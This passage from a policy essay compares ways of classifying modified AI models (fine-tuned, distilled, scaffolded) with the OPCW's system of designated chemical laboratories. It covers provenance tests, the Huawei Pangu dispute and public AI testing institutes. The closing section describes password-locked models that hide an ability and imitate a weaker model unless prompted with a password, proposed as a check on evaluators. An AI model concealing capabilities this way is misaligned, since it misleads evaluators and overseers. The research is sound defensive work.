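New York's deleted clause would also have excluded both student models, because its cost threshold was $5 million. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $2,100 and the s1 run less than $20.

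These gains are narrower than they look. Qwen had already been trained on a vast amount of mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident style but closed little of the gap on tasks that the examples did not cover. A student may therefore be close to its teacher in mathematics and far behind it in virology. Neither the teacher's rating nor the small size of the student's training run is enough to establish what the student can do.

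### One model, two scores

Scaffolding needs no training, so it adds nothing to a compute total, but it can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of reasoning, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error. People can solve all of these environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

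A harness is the software that shows the model each situation and passes its chosen action back. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text available to it as it works. The model's weights were the same with both harnesses, and the foundation published both scores on the same day.

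A treaty that set a threshold at 80% on such a test would include Astra with the harness on which it scored 99.9% and exclude it with the one on which it scored 62.7%. The foundation uses the lower score to compare companies, which is reasonable because a ranking should not reward whoever wrote the best software. The higher score is a better measure of what the model can do in practice. Similarly, the American chip rules use the highest speed that a manufacturer claims.

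The highest score is also temporary, because an evaluator can only test a model with the best harness available, and someone could write a better one next month. AI models can write harnesses too, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, so harnesses may soon improve without much human work. A threshold for scaffolded models therefore needs a safety margin or a date for repeating the test.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

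A rule that extends a listed model's status to its derivatives is useful only if someone can prove that a model is a derivative. The developer may not admit this, so an inspector has to compare the two models.

An inspector with access to both models' weights can look for traces of a common starting point. Training starts from random weights, and later fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test works because the units in a layer can change places without affecting what the model does. If two models started from separate random weights, no arrangement of one model's units should match the other model better than a random arrangement.

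The inspector measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one many times and measures again. If k of T shuffled copies are at least as similar as the real one,

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 999 shuffles is as similar, p is 0.001, meaning that unrelated models would produce a result this extreme only once in a thousand tests. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone can try to hide a model's origin by rearranging its units, so the researchers designed a second test that withstands this, though its results are not exact probabilities.

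Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared weights differently in *AWM*. Their method classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs without a mistake, even after heavy retraining. With no false alarms in 90 cases, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. If inspectors screened many models of which one in 100 was a hidden derivative, a 3% rate would make about three in four alarms false. Published error rates are therefore low enough for investigating a particular suspicion but not yet for mass screening.

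An inspector who can only ask a model questions has weaker evidence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measured how often two models continue a text in the same way and compared that rate with the rate for unrelated models. On more than 600 models, their test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of those it reported were correct. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

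The source model's developer can run a stronger test if it kept a record of the order in which the model saw its training data. Models memorize later material slightly better, and a derivative keeps some of this pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned models for this pattern in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. For all but six, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. If developers deposited a sealed record of the order with an inspectorate before release, the inspectorate could run the test without relying on them.

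It is hard to show that a model was distilled from a listed one. A student model trained from random initial weights shares no weights with its teacher, and one built on an open model, as DeepSeek's distilled models were, will show descent from that model instead. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) found that overlapping phrases don't reliably identify the teacher, although students do pick up their teachers' grammatical patterns. Many models have also been trained on other models' answers from the public web, so some resemblance may not come from deliberate distillation.

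The best evidence that one model was distilled from another may be the records kept by the original model's developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not which model, if any, was trained on them, and outsiders have to trust the company that holds the records.

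### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, a public dispute broke out over whether one AI model was derived from another, and nobody had the authority to settle it. The Chinese technology company Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. A group calling itself HonestAGI then published an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

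The group measured how widely the weights vary within each layer and compared the pattern across the layers of the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within days, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had based Pangu on further training of another company's model and said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then supported the accusation.

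The correlation is a reason to investigate but does not prove copying. Two teams that use similar designs and training recipes might produce similar patterns independently, and HonestAGI did not establish how often that happens across a large set of unrelated models. A shuffling test would be more convincing because it gives the probability of a chance match. Huawei's denial is not decisive either, because the company had an obvious interest in the outcome and did not publish training records that would settle the matter. Anyone could download both models, so the main obstacles to resolving the dispute were the lack of an accepted test and the lack of a neutral judge.

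Even proof that Pangu was derived from Alibaba's Qwen model might not have decided its legal status. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, with about 16 billion parameters active for each. That takes roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with about 1.6 × 10^24 for Qwen. If Huawei's figure is correct, it trained Pangu with far more than a third of the compute used for Qwen, so the EU would treat Huawei as the provider whether or not it started from Qwen. Under a rule like the American export control, Pangu would have been controlled if it was derived from a controlled model.

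### Inherited status or a new test

A rule of descent, under which derivatives keep the status of their source model, is cheap to apply because most derivatives need no testing. Alibaba counted more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models by early 2025. If an inspectorate tested each of them once, at the $429 cost of a typical GPT-6 Astra run in the British Zero Energy simulation, it would spend about $43 million, and one run would reveal little about a model's other abilities.

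A rule that covers every model derived from a listed one treats many harmless models as dangerous. A company may shrink a listed model until it can do little more than sort customer complaints, and every duty that applied to the original would still apply to the small version. The rule also misses some dangerous models, because an unlisted model can become dangerous after fine-tuning or with better software, and it would stay exempt because it doesn't descend from a listed model.

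New tests avoid both mistakes in principle, since they measure the model that people will actually use. They are also the only reliable way to classify a distilled model when nobody can identify its teacher model. But the result depends on the tester's effort and on the harness, and a modifier who wants to hide what the model can do has an incentive to test it badly.

Fine-tuned, distilled and scaffolded versions differ too much to share one rule. It seems best to presume that a fine-tuned version of a listed model is also listed, unless the modifier's test results show otherwise, because descent is fairly easy to show from the weights and extra training seldom removes an ability reliably. A distilled model should get its own test, because its training compute is almost no guide to its abilities and its ancestry is hard to prove. For scaffolded versions, the duty to test fits the original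 developer better than the thousands of people who add tools. The developer can test the model with the best scaffolding software available before release and repeat the test when the software improves.

Modified versions of an unlisted model need a different trigger for a new test, because they have no listed status to inherit. A fixed compute threshold would miss most of the cases described here. A more useful rule would require a new test whenever a modifier trains a model specifically in a listed field, such as biology or hacking, however little compute that takes. Regulators would have to rely partly on modifiers to report such training, because outsiders could not detect a run as small as that of s1 from a data centre's electricity use or a chip-maker's sales.

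## Which countries can make the determination

A rule that requires a test is of little use in a country where nobody can carry out the test. Only 24 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a laboratory that the OPCW has approved to analyse environmental samples, such as soil and water. Even fewer governments have an institute that can test an advanced AI model. Countries without these facilities have to send their samples abroad, accept someone else's result or do without one.

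### How a laboratory earns and loses designation

The OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental samples and for biomedical ones, such as blood and urine. Biomedical work needs experience with biological material and more sensitive instruments, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. A laboratory in any member state can apply, and beginners usually start with an easier competency test.

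To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited to analyse chemical warfare agents under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests and passed the last three it took.

In a proficiency test, laboratories receive samples to which another laboratory has added certain chemicals, and they must identify them. The environmental test that ended in March 2026 used seven, including thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard agent reacts with water. A laboratory that identifies all seven gets an A, and one that misses a single chemical gets a B. One that misses more but still finds over half gets a C, and one that finds fewer than half gets a D. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't in the sample gets an F, however many others it identifies correctly. To pass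 three tests in a row, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B.

This standard is demanding even for a good laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has an 80% chance of an A in each test, a 15% chance of a B and a 5% chance of something worse. Its chance of three As is 0.8³, or 51%, and its chance of two As and a B is 3 × 0.8² × 0.15, or 29%. It would therefore miss the standard about one time in five.

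Laboratories must support each chemical they identify with sufficient data. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals in the March 2026 test but got a D because its data were insufficient for all of them (OPCW, 2026). This strictness makes sense because the results may support an accusation against a government. The automatic F for a false positive makes sense too, since such an error could lead to a country being accused of using a chemical weapon it never had.

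A designated laboratory normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A laboratory that makes a mistake has to explain the cause and what it has done in response before it can take the next test.

Laboratories from different countries help run the tests. For the biomedical test that began in February 2026, the OPCW (2025) arranged for a British laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese one to help evaluate the results. A government that distrusts one laboratory therefore has less reason to dismiss the ratings.

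### Where the laboratories are

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in March 2026, four of them suspended. The suspended laboratories are presumably the only four with recent ratings below the required standard, which are in Japan, Poland, Romania and India. That leaves 25 working laboratories in 21 countries, including a second one in India.

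The results of the 2025 proficiency test (OPCW, 2025) are a useful guide to which laboratories can analyse biomedical samples. A laboratory with a good rating in one test may not be designated, but it has shown that it can do the work.

| Region | Designated for environmental samples, March 2026 | Rated A or B in the 2025 biomedical test |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Russia and Türkiye | 15 | 13 |
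| Rest of Asia | 10 | 8 |
| North America | 2 | 3 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

Brazil has the network's only laboratory in Latin America, and no Arab country has one. Russia and China have two each for environmental samples, and all four laboratories got an A in the March 2026 test. The network therefore extends beyond Western allies, but most of its laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, which may have a stake in the dispute that their analysis is meant to settle.

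The 2025 biomedical test used two nerve agents of the Novichok type and a breakdown product of each. Laboratories in 17 countries identified all four, not counting the two that helped run the test. The ability to recognise these agents is thus fairly widespread among countries with advanced laboratories. An agent without reference data, like the one used on Navalny in 2020, would be harder to identify.

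### What assistance has achieved

Algeria's experience shows how long it takes to build this capacity and how quickly a country can lose it. OPCW experts assessed the forensic laboratory of Algeria's gendarmerie in 2014 and drew up a plan for it. Its scientists trained at a designated laboratory in Finland, and in 2023 the European Union paid for a partnership with one in Germany. In July 2024 the Algerian laboratory became the only designated laboratory in Africa, according to the OPCW (2024).

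A year later, the laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals in an environmental test but also reported one that was not there, so it got an F (OPCW, 2025). In March 2026 it was no longer on the list of designated laboratories, probably because of the F, and Africa again had none.

The partnership was part of the OPCW's twinning programme, in which an experienced laboratory exchanges staff with one working towards designation. The OPCW also teaches at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague and at laboratories elsewhere. In the year to August 2025 it ran 17 laboratory courses for 209 people from 58 countries, according to its *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025). The OPCW says its 2026 programme included a course in Pretoria for African chemists and one at the Centre for chemists who support customs services.

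Test results are better evidence than attendance figures of what the participants' laboratories can do afterwards, and they show some progress in Africa. Nigeria's food and drug agency scored five of the seven chemicals in the 2025 environmental test and six in the next, which earned it a B. South Africa's Protechnik laboratory also scored six. A Moroccan police laboratory identified all seven as a trial participant. The year before, it had found none of the four chemicals in the biomedical test and reported two that were not there. Kenya's laboratory scored three as a trial participant, and Tanzania's reported six but scored none.

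Nigeria would still need an A in each of its next two tests to qualify for OPCW designation. But designation is a narrow measure of success. A laboratory that identifies six chemicals out of seven could already be very useful to its country's customs service by telling officers what is in a drum, even if the OPCW would not send it a sample from an alleged attack.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) supports drug laboratories on a larger scale. It supplies reference samples of controlled drugs and runs the International Collaborative Exercises, in which laboratories analyse unknown samples twice a year at no charge. Roughly 300 laboratories in more than 80 countries have taken part in recent rounds, by UNODC's count. Weak laboratories can join more easily because they learn of their mistakes in confidence and have no international status to lose. But a good result gives other countries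 little reason to accept a laboratory's later findings.

### What a country without a laboratory does

A government that cannot analyse a sample can ask for help abroad. Syria's new authorities have done this while the OPCW investigates the chemical weapons programme of the former regime. The OPCW (2026) reports that its teams and Syrian officials visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples at three of them. At one location, a sample from an earlier visit had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. To clarify that result, the teams took four more samples there for analysis at designated laboratories.

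Sending samples abroad gives a country access to the best laboratories, but it takes time, the samples must be guarded on the way, and the country has to trust people it did not choose. Splitting the samples between laboratories reduces the problem of trust. Uzumcu (2024), a former Director-General of the OPCW, recalls that after the 2013 attack on Ghouta in Syria, the OPCW's own laboratory split the samples and sent them to two designated laboratories, which both found sarin.

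Two matching results are much stronger evidence than one if the laboratories do not share a weakness. In the 2025 environmental test, at least 11 of the 16 regular participants that reported on time missed the same chemical. If neither laboratory has a method for detecting a substance, a second negative result adds very little.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories analyse which samples. This protects the laboratories from political pressure, but outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory belongs to a government involved in the dispute. Secrecy can also make a false claim harder to rebut. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found the incapacitating agent BZ in the Salisbury samples. The OPCW explained that it had put a BZ precursor into a control sample to check the laboratories' work. The explanation is convincing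 because such controls are normal practice, but most governments had no data to confirm it.

Many countries rely on another government's finding. Most members of the Convention had to judge the 2026 accusation about epibatidine this way because the five governments that made it had not published their laboratory data. A government that cannot check the data is likely to decide partly by whom it already trusts, so the finding may persuade few governments other than allies.

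The cheapest option is to leave the item unclassified. A customs service may store a suspicious drum indefinitely, or release it for lack of a legal reason to hold it. Either way, no controlled chemical appears in the country's records. Anyone who compares countries by the seizures or new drugs they report could therefore wrongly conclude that a country that lacks laboratories has few drugs.

### Public institutes that test AI models

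Far fewer countries can test advanced AI models, and the public institutes that do so differ mainly in whether they can demand access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It has no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, so it tests models under voluntary agreements, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Companies have reason to agree, because AISI's specialists may find a danger before customers do. But a company can also refuse, or give the institute too little time for testing.

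The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the measurement agency NIST, also depends on agreements with developers. It signed its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, roughly an eighth of the later annual budget of the UK's AISI. As part of the US government, it has access to classified knowledge about weapons that a private tester would lack, but with that budget it can test only a few models in depth.

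The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not need companies' agreement to examine their models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This comes closest to the OPCW's arrangement, in which a public body chooses an outside laboratory. But the power covers only general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Commission must first find the company's documents insufficient or have a particular reason to investigate systemic risks.

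In November 2024, AI safety institutes formed an international network with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and no Latin American country joined as a founder. China, which has some of the leading AI developers, was not a founding member. The OPCW can send a sample to a Chinese or Russian laboratory that has passed the same tests as a British one, whereas a finding by this network would come only from its members' institutes. China would therefore have much the same reason to distrust the finding that Russia gives for rejecting Western findings about poisons.

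### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, who are outside testers working within an AI company, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

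Musk's post may refer to Amodei's whole essay, which also called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. Most of the public disagreement has been about that pace. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can hold that view and still accept outside evaluators. Later that month Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord that includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and an auditor who reviews a company's controls may never test a model.

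In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks companies to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see much more than a visitor with a few days of access. It could follow a model through training, test it without its safeguards, ask to see failed experiments, and spot a dangerous ability before the company decided how to describe the model to the public. But an evaluator that the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, as do the laboratories that exporters hire to test their chips.

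A shared pool of evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators, rotate them between companies and protect them from being fired for their findings. For an international agreement, that body would also have to include countries that distrust each other, as the OPCW's network does. Companies would probably object to letting evaluators from a rival country learn how their most valuable models work.

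### Dividing a sample and sharing a model

A chemist can divide a few millilitres of blood into several tubes, send them to different countries and keep one sealed in case of a dispute. An AI model is technically even easier to share, since a copy of its weights is identical to the original. However, anyone with a copy has the whole product and could steal or leak it. The developer of a closed model therefore normally keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets testers send questions to the model.

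The developer then decides when testing starts, how long it lasts and which safeguards are off. It may also be able to see the questions, which makes it harder for an institute to reuse a secret test. A tester who sees only the answers cannot be sure they come from the version the developer will release, and a second institute that repeats the test a month later may be given a different version.

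A developer could fix some of this without handing over the weights. It could keep the tested version available and give each institute that version's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight changes. An inspector in the data centre could then check that every institute had tested the same model. The institutes would still need the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, whereas the OPCW's laboratories can test a blood sample without the poisoner's cooperation.

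Open models are much more like chemical samples than closed ones are, because any institute can download the weights. In 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method and how they ran the model could change the results. Two institutes that disagree about a model may therefore need to compare their software before they can tell whether either has made a mistake.

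The OPCW's proficiency tests could help here because they assess the laboratory instead of the sample. An AI equivalent would give evaluators a model with a hidden ability, known to the test's organisers, and check whether they find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The models performed well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password.

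An international body could use models like these to decide which institutes' results count. It would have to keep designing new ones, since evaluators would soon learn to look for passwords and might still miss an ability hidden in some other way. But a government with no institute of its own would at least know how often the evaluators it relied on had missed a hidden ability.
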